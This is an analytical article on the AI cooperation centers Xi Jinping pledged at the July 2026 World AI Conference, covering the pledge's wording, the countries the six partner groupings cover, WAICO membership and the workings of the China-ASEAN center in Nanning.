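# The AI cooperation centers Xi Jinping announced in Shanghai in July 2026

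## What did Xi Jinping announce in Shanghai on July 17, 2026?

On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping, the president of China, announced that China would develop "international AI application cooperation centers" with six groupings of countries over the next five years. He named no site, budget, operator or opening date for any of the centers. The promise takes up part of one sentence near the end of a long speech, and that sentence is the main source of information about it from that day.

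Xi spoke at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly trade fair and political meeting in Shanghai. The ninth edition ran from July 17 to 20, 2026, according to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists organized by DigiChina, Stanford University's project on Chinese technology policy. The government held a "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" alongside it. Participants represented more than 100 countries and international organizations, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and UN secretary-general António Guterres also spoke at the opening. The guests included Kao Kim Hourn, secretary-general of the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, one of the six groupings, according to KrASIA's *Xi dabbles in AI diplomacy at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian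 PMs*.

Xi had never attended WAIC in person before. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in the DigiChina forum that Xi made his fullest earlier remarks on AI in study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, and that outsiders saw only summaries. The full text of the Shanghai speech is public in two languages, so readers can check exactly what Xi promised.

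The speech repeatedly refers to the "Global South", the usual collective name for developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and to "AI capacity building", which means helping a country gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions it needs to use, adapt and build AI itself. According to World Bank figures cited in Wang (2026), *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单*, a commentary for the state-run China News Service, high-income countries have 87% of AI models and 91% of venture capital funding, while low-income countries have less than 0.1% of data center capacity. Chinese official language sets an ambitious goal for capacity building, such as helping partners "leapfrog from technology importers to independent innovators", as a June article in China Daily (2026) put it.

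The six groupings differ a good deal in kind:

- ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, is the regional organization of Southeast Asia.
- The League of Arab States, or Arab League, brings together the Arab countries of the Middle East and North Africa.
- The African Union is the organization of the whole African continent.
- CELAC, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, is a forum of governments in the Americas that leaves out the United States and Canada.
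- The Shanghai Cooperation Organization is a Eurasian security and economic body that China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded in 2001.
- BRICS is a group of large emerging economies. It takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since admitted others.

China itself belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and to BRICS, but not to the other four.

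### The sentence that contains the pledge

The official English text is Xi's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), which the state news agency Xinhua published that afternoon. Most of it covers general principles under four headings: openness, safety, respect for different civilizations, and global governance. Xi then pledged training places, cooperation centers, and access to MAZU, a Chinese AI-powered weather-warning system. He said the purpose was to support AI development worldwide and advance "global AI capacity building".

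The foreign affairs office of Yunnan province posted Xi's speech in Chinese and English side by side (*习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*, 2026). The two versions do not match exactly, and the differences matter most for the centers.

| Promise | Official English | Key words in Chinese | Closer rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | "provide developing countries with 5,000 opportunities" | 面向发展中国家提供 | provide, oriented toward developing countries |
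| Cooperation centers | "develop … centers with" the six groupings | 面向 … 建设 | build, oriented toward the six groupings |
| Weather warnings | "enable 30 countries to use" MAZU | 在30个国家落地应用 | put into use in 30 countries |

Xi described the centers using the word 面向 (miànxiàng), which literally means "facing" and in official Chinese prose marks the audience or beneficiary of an activity. The English phrase "develop centers with the African Union" will probably suggest a joint project, perhaps with a building in Africa, but the Chinese implies neither. Xi used the same word for the training places, where it identifies developing countries as the recipients without implying that the courses must take place there.

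For the MAZU weather system, the Chinese text does specify a location, using the ordinary word for "in", 在, before "30 countries". The same sentence uses "oriented toward" for the centers. It therefore doesn't promise to build them in the partner regions, though it doesn't prove that they will be in China either. Official speeches reuse stock phrases, and a center in Cairo could also be "oriented toward" the Arab League.

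The Korean and Russian versions are closer to the Chinese wording. Xinhua's Korean report, *中 시진핑, WAIC서 글로벌 AI 발전 지원책 발표* (2026), describes China building the centers 대상으로, roughly "aimed at", the six groupings. *Китай нашел ответ на вызовы эпохи* (2026), a Russian text that the translation site InoSMI credits to Xinhua, uses для, "for". The English "with" looks like the outlier, but it is the official translation, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) repeats it, so a partner government could reasonably hold China to it.

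The phrase also has a precedent in the China-ASEAN Countries AI Application Cooperation Center, which is in Nanning, a city in southern China, and serves countries abroad. Xinhua's *活力中国调研行丨走进中国—东盟国家人工智能应用合作中心* (2026) describes the center's work as 面向东盟, "oriented toward ASEAN". The center's name is also nearly the same as those of the bodies in the pledge. However, Xi did not mention Nanning in the speech or present it as a model for the rest.

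Less importantly, the wording also leaves open whether the centers must be new and how many there will be. The verb 建设 can mean building something new or expanding something that exists, and so can the English "develop", so China could count an enlarged existing body toward the promise. Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, and the English version has "centers" followed by a list of six partners, without "one each". Six centers is the natural reading, but one center serving two groupings, or several for the African Union alone, would also fit the text.

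### What "application" implies

The word "application" in the title narrows the centers' purpose. In Chinese policy language, it means using AI in industries and public services, as opposed to doing basic research or writing rules. Xi made this distinction earlier in the speech, when he listed "technological innovation, industrial development and scenario-based application of AI" as separate goals. A "scenario" here is a specific setting where someone might use AI, such as a hospital, a port or a farm.

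Xinhua's *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), the text of a proposal China made in September 2025, similarly calls for "deep integration of AI into the economic and social development" of countries. On the day of the speech, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, and other departments issued an action plan on AI cooperation. The full text, in Yicai's *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026), lists science, manufacturing, health care, education, agriculture and governance as fields where AI should be used. These fields share one of the plan's eight headings. Computing power, open-source software, talent, technical standards and safety each have their own, which suggests that the planners see application as one kind of work among several.

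Xinhua describes the Nanning center's division of labor as research and development in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, integration in Guangxi (the region around Nanning), and application in ASEAN. Under this arrangement, the center takes products developed in the three cities and fits them together for customers in the partner countries.

If the new centers follow that pattern, their staff would find uses for AI, adapt existing Chinese models and match Chinese companies with foreign clients, rather than train new frontier models or draft regulations. That work is useful, and for many countries perhaps the most useful kind. But it doesn't quite fit the goal of turning importers into innovators, since a country can apply a great deal of imported AI without learning to build any. At the same ceremony, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that no country should remain merely a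 consumer of AI, China Daily reported.

Xi did not define "application center," and a center with that name could still run courses or a laboratory.

### How news agencies reported the pledge

Many readers outside China never learned that Xi had promised centers. The Associated Press story carried by Fortune, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), reported that China will "expand AI cooperation with" the six groupings, and named all six. It also gave the 5,000 training places and the 30 countries for the weather system, but did not use the word "center". The same sentence about cooperation appears in the version on the US broadcaster PBS's site, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026), and in a shorter version from Michigan Public, *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026).

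At 12:20 Shanghai time, Xinhua published a short English report that mentioned the centers, and at 17:40 it published the full speech in English. The Fortune version is time-stamped about six hours after that, so lack of information cannot explain why the later versions leave out the centers. More likely, a reporter with one line for a clumsy official title shortened it to "cooperation". That made the pledge harder to verify, because anyone can check in 2031 whether a center exists, but almost any meeting or memorandum would count as expanded cooperation.

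Other outlets were even less specific. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW with material from Reuters and AFP, described plans to "cooperate with several international bodies" and give them opportunities in AI, but did not mention centers. The Next Web's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* summarized the offer as capacity building for partners in Africa, Latin America, Asia and BRICS.

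China Daily, by contrast, gave the official title in full, named every grouping and kept the wording "develop … with". This detail was not limited to Chinese state media. *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026), from bne IntelliNews, a business news service that covers emerging markets, also named the centers and all six partners. The article changed the verb to "establish", which makes the promise sound more like six new institutions than the official text does.

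Even the Chinese coverage did not lead with the centers. Xinhua's short midday report, *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026), headlined the training places and gave the centers one sentence further down. Wang's commentary that evening had a little more on the centers, but no detail about what one would contain. Wang argued that the training places address developing countries' worst shortage, skilled people. Wang wrote of the centers that China wants to build a complete "symbiotic ecosystem" (共生生态) through cooperation, and contrasted this with Western countries that put up walls.

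### What the sentence commits China to

Xi announced the centers as an intention, in wording that commits only China to act. The partners had not, at least publicly, agreed to them. According to the Foreign Ministry's account of the day, the visiting leaders welcomed Xi's proposals in general terms, but the account includes no agreement about centers with any of the six groupings. By contrast, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of another new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the day before.

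Within those limits, the commitment is real. Xi made it in person, in front of foreign leaders, with the words "I hereby announce". He named the partners, set a time period, and promised a specific kind of body, AI cooperation centers.

The five-year period could end in July 2031, five years after the speech, or at the end of 2030, when China's 15th Five-Year Plan ends. Xi used the same phrase, 未来5年 ("the next five years"), for the plan a few paragraphs earlier, and officials may well be working to that calendar. It is also unclear what has to happen by then, since "develop" could mean that a center is open and busy or that construction has begun.

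Xi set measurable targets for the training and weather promises, 5,000 places and 30 countries, but for the centers he gave no budget and no number of staff, projects, companies or people served. He also didn't say which ministry would be responsible for them or who would pay, which matters more for a poor country than for a Gulf state. The NDRC would be an obvious candidate to run them, but the centers don't appear in its action plan of the same day. The closest item is a line about building platforms for cross-border industrial cooperation.

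A wide range of outcomes would keep the promise as Xi worded it in Chinese. The centers could be six offices in Chinese cities, each matching local companies with customers in one region, or six well-equipped institutes in places like Jakarta, Cairo and Addis Ababa, with local engineers on the staff.

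## Which countries would the centers serve?

The six groupings have 120 member countries besides China, with a combined population of roughly five billion. Xi named organizations rather than countries, so these 120 are possible users of the centers.

| Grouping | Members | Who belongs | New to the count | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | 55 | All 54 African members of the UN, plus the Sahrawi Republic | 55 | 55 |
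| Arab League | 22 | Algeria, Comoros, Djibouti, Egypt, Libya, Mauritania, Morocco, Somalia, Sudan and Tunisia in Africa; Bahrain, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Oman, Palestine, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Syria, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen outside it | 12 | 67 |
| CELAC | 33 | Every independent country in the Americas except the United States and Canada | 33 | 100 |
| ASEAN | 11 | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste, Vietnam | 11 | 111 |
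| Shanghai Cooperation Organization | 10 | Belarus, China, India, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 9 | 120 |
| BRICS | 11 | Brazil, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Iran, Russia, Saudi Arabia (disputed), South Africa, the United Arab Emirates | 0 | 120 |

The last two columns exclude China and count every other country once, in the first grouping where it appears. Ten of the Arab League's 22 members are African, so the League adds 12. CELAC and ASEAN share no members with the groupings above them, so all their members count. BRICS adds no countries, because each of its ten members besides China already belongs to one of the other five groupings.

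Two memberships are in dispute. One is that of the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco mostly controls. The African Union's page *Member States* includes the republic among 55 members, while African Studies Centre Leiden's *African Union member* (2017), last updated in April 2026, omits it and lists 54. Morocco left the African Union's predecessor in 1984 over the republic's admission and did not return until 2017, according to the encyclopedia article *Member states of the African Union*. China does not recognize the republic either, so for practical purposes the count is 119.

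The other dispute is about whether Saudi Arabia is a BRICS member. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, lists it as a full member since January 1, 2024. The Saudi government did not confirm at the time that it had joined, and other lists call it an invited country. The total number of countries is the same either way, because Saudi Arabia is also in the Arab League.

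Taiwan is a larger practical problem. At the start of 2026, eight of the 120 countries recognized Taiwan and so had no diplomatic relations with China: Eswatini in Africa, and Belize, Guatemala, Haiti, Paraguay, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in CELAC. A center for all of CELAC would in principle be open to its seven members on this list. But China left out Eswatini when it offered tariff-free trade to 53 African countries, and it could well leave out countries that recognize Taiwan here too. Without these eight and the Sahrawi Republic, 111 countries remain.

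### Countries with a choice of centers

Nineteen of the 120 countries belong to more than one grouping. Only Egypt belongs to three: the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS. An Egyptian hospital looking for an AI system to read X-rays might have three centers to approach. Indonesia could turn to the ASEAN or BRICS center, India to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization or BRICS center, and the United Arab Emirates to the Arab League or BRICS center.

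These overlaps don't match countries' needs. Jiang's table of strategies shows that the Emirates published a national AI strategy in 2017, the same year as China and before any other BRICS member. The Emirates also has plenty of money to buy AI systems. Malawi and Nepal are much poorer, but Malawi would have one center and Nepal none. Some poor countries do benefit from the overlaps, including Sudan and Somalia, which belong to both the African Union and the Arab League.

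The purpose of a BRICS center is less clear. It would reach no country that the other five miss, even if it also served the ten "partner countries" that BRICS had in 2025, such as Nigeria, Thailand and Bolivia, so the case for it has to rest on something other than coverage. Jiang describes a group with about 3.8 billion people and a third of the world's economic output (both figures include China) that lacks joint platforms for presenting its views on international AI rules. A BRICS center might help with that, but it would then be doing diplomacy among large economies more than helping countries apply AI.

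### Developing countries outside all six

About 25 developing countries in Asia and the Pacific belong to none of the six groupings. Twelve are Pacific island states, from Papua New Guinea, by far the largest, to Tuvalu and Nauru. Six are in South Asia: Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka. Bangladesh, with around 175 million people, is the most populous country the plan leaves out. The rest are Mongolia, North Korea, Turkmenistan, Turkey, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia. A few poorer European countries, such as Moldova, also belong to none of the groupings.

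The gap probably comes from China's choice of partners, not a decision to exclude anyone. China picked large, established organizations, and neither the Pacific Islands Forum nor the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation was among them. The Pacific forum includes Australia and New Zealand, and the South Asian association has not held a summit since 2014 because of the rivalry between India and Pakistan.

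Some of these countries might still be served through the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which has partner states as well as its ten members. As of 2025, eight of those partners were not among the 120 countries counted: Afghanistan, Armenia, Azerbaijan, the Maldives, Mongolia, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Turkey. If the center served partners too, the total would rise to 128. This would add no Pacific island countries, and Bangladesh and Bhutan would be the only South Asian countries left out.

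The training places are less restricted. Xi offered them to developing countries in general, so an official from Fiji or Bangladesh could apply for one.

### Which groupings could sign an agreement

A joint center needs a partner that can sign contracts, hold a bank account, employ staff and answer letters after the summit is over. To do this, an international organization needs a permanent secretariat and legal personality, which means the law gives it rights and duties separate from those of its members. Four of the six groupings have both.

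ASEAN has a secretariat in Jakarta and a charter that gives it legal personality. The Arab League has a general secretariat in Cairo, and the African Union has a large executive body, the African Union Commission, in Addis Ababa. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization's secretariat is in Beijing, which makes it the easiest partner for a Chinese ministry, at least logistically.

The 33 members of the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC) could endorse a center in a declaration, but one of them would probably have to host it and sign for it. NTI's *Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC)*, a profile by a US nonprofit that follows arms control, lists CELAC's official bodies as summits, meetings of foreign ministers, specialized meetings, a temporary presidency, and a small steering group of countries around that presidency. In the declaration of its Bogotá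 summit in March 2026, CELAC (2026) called itself a space for dialogue, consultation and political coordination. Uruguay's president, Yamandú Orsi, took over the presidency at that summit, according to El Cronista's *Orsi asume la presidencia de la Celac*. The post usually changes hands every year, so over a five-year project China would deal with about five governments in turn.

BRICS is similar. Jiang describes it as a "cooperation mechanism" of leaders' summits and ministerial meetings. It has no charter or secretariat, and the country in the chair organizes the year's work. India held the chair in 2026, and by the usual rotation China takes over in 2027, which would be a convenient time to open a BRICS center. BRICS countries did set up one body that can sign contracts, the New Development Bank in Shanghai, but it is a lender with its own treaty and membership.

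Because of this difference, the African Union Commission could complain if China signed an agreement with it and then did nothing. Nobody could complain on behalf of CELAC as an institution, though any member could complain for itself.

### Why "with the African Union" may mean single governments

Even where a grouping can sign an agreement, much of the work would need separate agreements with individual countries. The African Union Commission can help choose priorities and endorse projects, but it does not run hospitals, schools or power grids, or decide whether Kenyan health records may leave Kenya. To test a diagnostic tool in Kenyan clinics, a center would need permission from Kenya's government. A physical center would need land, electricity, visas and probably tax exemptions from its host country.

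China's diplomacy in Africa already works mostly this way. Its main channel is the Forum on China-Africa Cooperation, whose members are China, the African Union Commission and the 53 African countries that have relations with Beijing. The forum announces totals for the continent, and Chinese agencies then settle most projects with one government at a time. The format also lets China avoid meeting with Eswatini and the Sahrawi Republic, which are full members of the African Union but have no relations with Beijing.

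Governments also signed WAICO's founding agreement individually. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names deputy prime ministers who signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. An organization such as the African Union can get observer status at most, according to the summary of the agreement in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

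China has sometimes built for a regional organization itself. It built the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa and later a headquarters for the union's disease-control agency. An AI cooperation center could follow that model, but those buildings were for existing staff, whereas an AI center would need users in dozens of countries, each with its own ministries and rules.

### How the list compares with WAICO's members

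WAICO's signatories give a rough indication of how many of the 120 countries are willing to sign on to a Chinese-led AI project. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that ten of the 29 countries that signed the founding agreement on July 16 were African and 12 were Asian. SESEC lists all 29, and all but Serbia belong to at least one of the six groupings. Leaving out China as well, 27 of the 120 countries signed, or fewer than a quarter.

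Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed on July 30 and 31, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). All but Georgia belong to at least one of the six groups, so 34 of the groups' 120 member countries had then signed. The table's figures for the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and BRICS include China.

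| Grouping | Signed by July 16 | Signed by July 31 | Major members that had not signed by July 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | 10 of 55 | 13 of 55 | Nigeria, Egypt, DR Congo |
| Arab League | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 | Egypt, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| CELAC | 4 of 33 | 5 of 33 | Mexico, Colombia, Argentina |
| ASEAN | 5 of 11 | 7 of 11 | Philippines, Thailand, Singapore |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organization | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | India |
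| BRICS | 6 of 11 | 7 of 11 | India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |

Another country had joined by November 9, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. Guo did not name the new member. By then, China had become the first member to ratify the agreement.

Support is strongest near China, in Central and Southeast Asia, and thin in the Arab world and Latin America. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members account for nearly half the world's territory and population. Their share of the population looks closer to two-fifths, and China alone has more than 40% of the members' combined population.

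A government that stayed out of WAICO may still want a cooperation center. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai opening, although Thailand had not signed on to WAICO the day before. Joining an intergovernmental organization is a public, political act, and governments have reasons to avoid it that have little to do with AI in hospitals or farming. One reason is the United States, which signed a rival "AI Opportunity Statement" with 35 countries in June 2026. As of mid-July, Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups, according to a person familiar with the US administration's position whom Reuters quoted and bne IntelliNews cited. Using a center requires less commitment from a government than joining either group, because a health ministry can try a Chinese diagnostic tool without the foreign ministry signing anything.

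India, the hardest case, has about 1.5 billion people, more than any other country on the list, and would have access to two centers. Both centers would belong to groupings that include India and decide by consensus, so China would need India's agreement for either grouping to formally adopt its center. China could avoid needing that agreement by building the centers in China, as the Chinese wording of the pledge allows.

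## How does the existing center for Southeast Asia in Nanning work?

The China-ASEAN Countries AI Application Cooperation Center in Nanning looks for uses for Chinese AI in Southeast Asia and connects Chinese companies with customers there. It has a showroom, a catalog of problems that AI might solve in ASEAN countries, and offices in three of them. It is the clearest working example of the kind of body Xi promised. China started on it ten months before the pledge, and Xi did not say whether it counts toward it.

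Nanning is the capital of Guangxi, which borders Vietnam. Guangxi is not one of China's main AI research regions. Its advantages are its location, its speakers of Southeast Asian languages and the China-ASEAN Expo, a trade fair Nanning has hosted every year since 2004. Xinhua's *In pics* (2026) describes the center as a platform for Guangxi to carry out the national AI strategy and deepen cooperation with ASEAN. The center is therefore also meant to bring AI business to Guangxi, which affects how its figures should be read.

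### From a city plan to a national project

The center began as a city project. In March 2025, Nanning officials announced plans for a cluster of computing centers, a collection of language data for Southeast Asia, and an AI school at Guangxi University to train people from ASEAN countries, according to China Daily's *Nanning to establish China-ASEAN AI center* (2025). Work on an exhibition center of about 19,000 square meters started in April. It includes a service hall, an exhibition hall, a "smart factory" and a training base, according to China Daily's *Exhibition Center of China-ASEAN AI center starts construction* (2025). By late August the first phase was in trial operation, according to *Nanning of S China's Guangxi cultivates AI industry oriented toward ASEAN* (2025), a People's Daily article republished by CCPIT, China's trade promotion council.

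At that stage the project was usually called the China-ASEAN AI Innovation Cooperation Center. On September 18, 2025, the NDRC and the Guangxi government officially launched construction of the "Application" center at a meeting of Chinese and ASEAN ministers in Nanning. The NDRC said it would build AI infrastructure, offer open-source platforms and train people, according to Xinhua's *China-ASEAN AI application center construction officially launched* (2025). The launch seems to have given national backing and a new name to a project that already had a building and signed contracts. Official descriptions from before and after the change list the same four roles for the center: a public service portal, a showroom, a management hub and a channel for investment. Some Guangxi officials were still using the old name in 2026, which makes the project's records harder to trace.

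On May 26, 2026, Chinese companies set up an alliance around the center. Seetao's *China ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Center established in Guangxi* (2026), an article on a Chinese trade news site, names the chip designer Moore Threads and the telecom equipment maker ZTE among the founders. The first 55 members cover computing, models, data, devices and investment funds. The alliance is supposed to help Chinese companies with problems abroad, such as intellectual property, compliance with local rules and incompatible standards.

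The center was still unfinished in autumn 2026. Lu Xinning, a vice-chair of the Guangxi government, told a press conference on September 1 that Guangxi was working all out to build it, as Yuan (2026), in *第23届东博会将首次发布东盟需求清单*, reported. Visitors could already go in, however. Journalists who toured the showroom in October found glasses that translate Vietnamese into Chinese, a machine for diagnosis in traditional Chinese medicine and a robot that serves coffee, according to Yang, Li and Zhai (2026), in *南宁“数字水闸”*, an article for China News Service. They also quote Hu Yu, the center's full-time deputy director, who has compared Nanning to a sluice gate. Upstream is a flood of technology from Chinese AI companies, downstream are the very varied needs of ASEAN countries, and the two find a matching water level in Nanning. (Water runs through a sluice in one direction, which may not be the part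 of the image Hu wanted to stress.)

### How a request becomes a project

A scheme that the Guangxi government started in March 2026 shows most clearly how the center divides work among China's biggest cities, Guangxi and ASEAN. The scheme's Chinese name, 揭榜挂帅 (jiēbǎng guàshuài), means roughly "take down the notice and take command". A government publishes a problem, and any team that believes it can solve it may apply. Chinese ministries already used this method for domestic research, and Guangxi extended it abroad.

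Guangxi officials collect needs from ASEAN countries, sort them and publish a list of challenges. Chinese teams then bid to solve them, in principle together with ASEAN researchers. Guangxi brings in the chosen technology and adapts it before sending it to the customer, according to Xinhua's *首批面向东盟AI“跨境揭榜挂帅”场景发布* (2026). Adapting might mean retraining a model on Lao or Malay text, or making a drone system work with a particular airport's equipment. Science and Technology Daily's *开创“高精度、强赋能”的AI合作新范式* (2026) quotes the slogan that ASEAN sets the questions, Guangxi posts the notice, and both sides cooperate on the answer.

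Guangxi published the first 14 challenges on September 16, 2026. They came from seven ASEAN countries, including Brunei, Indonesia and Laos. The requests include a system to inspect Indonesian highways from the air and ground, drones to check the pavement at Lao airports, and machines to help harvest palm fruit. A technical official at Laos's civil aviation authority told Science and Technology Daily that the Lao side used to sit passively through presentations of Chinese technology, but could now put forward its airports' real problems and attract the most suitable Chinese team.

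A challenge is better than a sales pitch, at least as a design, because it lets the customer say what would count as a solution before anyone builds anything. But Guangxi still decides which needs make the list, and the published accounts include no details about prize money or who will pay for a finished system. The challenges were less than three months old in early December, too early for results. Sun Ruijun, who heads Guangxi's science department, wants at least 100 joint projects over three years, which would mean finding many more problems of this kind.

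The center also keeps a much longer catalog of possible uses of AI. By September 2026 it had recorded more than 1,000, opened 279 of them to developers and backed more than 30 cross-border projects, according to Xinhua's *Beyond expo floor, AI opens new frontiers in China-ASEAN cooperation* (2026). If those projects came out of the catalog, about 3% of the entries have become projects. That is not a bad rate for business leads, but it means the number of projects is a better guide to the center's size than the number of entries.

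Companies that take up a request can get several kinds of support from the center and other bodies in Nanning.

**Showrooms.** The center has its own exhibition hall and also benefits from the expo, which ran from September 17 to 21, 2026, and brought together more than 3,400 companies. For the first time, the organizers gave ASEAN countries an area to display their needs. They also opened an "AI marketplace" where more than 70 companies sold about 500 products. Before the opening, software had paired buyers and sellers more than 8,000 times and arranged nearly 2,000 in-person meetings.

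**Computing power.** An ASEAN company can use models and processors in Nanning remotely instead of building its own data center, according to Yang Yexi of Runjian, a Nanning technology company. This requires good international connections, which were not quite ready in October 2026. The main construction work on Nanning's international telecom gateway was complete, but Guangxi was still bringing it into service. The China News Service article gives a bandwidth of about 64 terabits per second at the end of 2025, but that figure covers Guangxi's links to other Chinese provinces, not its capacity toward Hanoi or Jakarta.

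**Language data.** Models work poorly in languages for which little digital text or speech exists, such as Lao and Khmer. Guangxi has promoted two voluntary standards, one for building collections of ASEAN language data and one for checking their quality. A training base in Malaysia has logged more than 1,900 hours of data labeling in several languages. The figure could mean hours of work, about what one full-time employee does in a year, or hours of labeled speech, which would be more substantial but still small for several languages.

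**Finance** is the vaguest part of the center's work. Its official roles include channeling investment, and the September expo had a new 10,000-square-meter area for AI and finance. China's central bank joined the expo's organizers for the first time and brought in the big state banks, which showed services such as cross-border digital payments. Easier payments help companies that already have a deal, but a Lao hospital that can't afford a diagnostic system needs a loan or a grant, and neither Guangxi nor the NDRC has announced a fund at the center for such purchases.

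### What the project counts measure

Chinese officials and state media report the center's progress mainly as numbers of signed projects.

| Date | Chinese ("domestic") projects signed | ASEAN or foreign side | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 51 | 16 ASEAN-based projects | The center |
| December 2025 | 61 | 14 ASEAN companies signed | The center |
| August 2026 | 102 | 19 foreign-funded AI companies | The center and its attached business parks |
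| September 2026 | 21 more AI projects, with no split between Chinese and foreign | Not given | The expo |

The 2025 figures come from China Daily's *China-ASEAN AI Center secures over 60 projects* (2025) and Xinhua's report on the October tour. The figures for August and September 2026 come from Xinhua's *AI拓展中国—东盟产业协作新空间* (2026). The count began before construction officially started, so at least 51 of the 61 projects signed by December 2025 date from the city's original project.

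Some of the table's increase from 61 to 102 in eight months is probably real growth, but the later figure includes the attached parks, while the earlier one, as published, covers only the center. Adding the 21 expo projects to get 123 would also be risky, because Xinhua did not report whether they belong to the center. Those projects cover computing, semiconductors, robots and digital services for export.

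The figures for foreign companies and projects are even harder to follow. In August 2025 there were 16 ASEAN-based projects, and the People's Daily article also put the number of ASEAN companies at the center at 16. In December there were 14 ASEAN companies, so either two left or the definition changed. The 19 companies in August 2026 are described as "foreign-funded", but they may not all be from ASEAN, since Chinese statistics usually count investors from Hong Kong as foreign.

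More importantly, the fastest-growing figure is the number of deals on the Chinese side. A "domestic project" is presumably an agreement with a Chinese company, often to open an office or invest in Nanning. A hundred such agreements would benefit Guangxi even if no clinic or farm in ASEAN ever used the results. None of the totals shows what the contracts are worth, how many projects have started, how many users there are abroad or what share of systems are still running after a year.

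Reported orders may not be firm. A Beijing company, Maimai, has led the development of a model that counts the fruit on a durian tree in about 3 seconds, compared with about 300 for a person. Its marketing manager told Xinhua in September that the company had signed orders in June for about 20,000 robots in Malaysia. Science and Technology Daily reported the same week that the technology had drawn orders of intent, which a customer can usually drop, for more than 10,000 machines across the ASEAN market.

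In Xinhua's own coverage, Liu Jianmin, a professor of AI and big data at Guangxi University of Finance and Economics, warned that computing scale and the number of contracts cannot be the only measures of success. Liu would also look at whether the technology suits local industry and benefits companies and consumers. In Xinhua's English report, Liu added that a system nobody uses, can afford or can keep running "remains just an exhibit", however accurate it is. These are better tests than the ones in the table, and the center could apply them fairly easily to its 30 or so cross-border projects by publishing who uses each system, who pays for it and who repairs it.

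### The power-line model in Laos

In a project that Chinese media often cite, drones photograph high-voltage power lines in Laos and an AI model searches the pictures for damaged or badly fitted parts. By September 2026 the model had covered four lines, processed 26,000 images and flagged about 3,600 defects, according to Xinhua. An inspector at Laos's national transmission company said that staff used to check the pictures one by one, while the model gets through more than a thousand in a few minutes.

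This is a sensible use of AI because the work is dull and a missed crack can cut off a town's electricity. But Xinhua did not report how many of the 3,600 were false alarms, how many real defects the model missed, or how many the company has repaired. An inspector needs the first two figures to judge how well the model works and whether a person still has to check the pictures.

China Southern Power Grid, the state-owned utility that supplies Guangxi and four other southern provinces, built the model. The quoted inspector works for the Lao transmission company and evidently uses the results. That company is a joint venture between Laos's state electricity company and China Southern Power Grid, and Reuters reported in 2020 that the Chinese side would take the majority stake. China Southern Power Grid therefore supplied its own tool to a company it partly owns, and it might well have done so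 without a center in Nanning. Neither Xinhua nor China News Service reported what the center contributed.

The biggest gap in the published accounts is that they don't describe any training for the Lao staff, either in using the system or in maintaining the model. The staff may have learned to fly the drones, check the alerts and plan repairs around them, which are useful skills. To maintain the model themselves, they would also need to label new images, retrain it when equipment changes and know where the data is stored.

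Other projects divide the work differently. In Laos and Cambodia, a Guangxi company and local partners have tested a system that tracks pests and guides the growing of tropical crops on more than 1,300 hectares. The project's head told Xinhua that it uses local field data and includes training. The disease-control center in Chongzuo, a Guangxi city on the border with Vietnam, works with neighboring Vietnamese provinces on a bilingual warning system. Its manager says the system can cut the time for reporting an outbreak from four hours to 30 minutes.

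For its solar project in Malaysia, Runjian monitors nearly 3,000 sites from Nanning, with a combined capacity of almost 300 megawatts. Runjian's Yang said the system had cut labor costs by more than 20% and raised power output by up to 5%. The panels' owners benefit, but because the monitoring takes place in China, Malaysian technicians have less chance to learn it, and some may lose inspection work. "Application in ASEAN" covers both this project and the crop project, although their local effects differ greatly.

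### Branches in Laos and elsewhere

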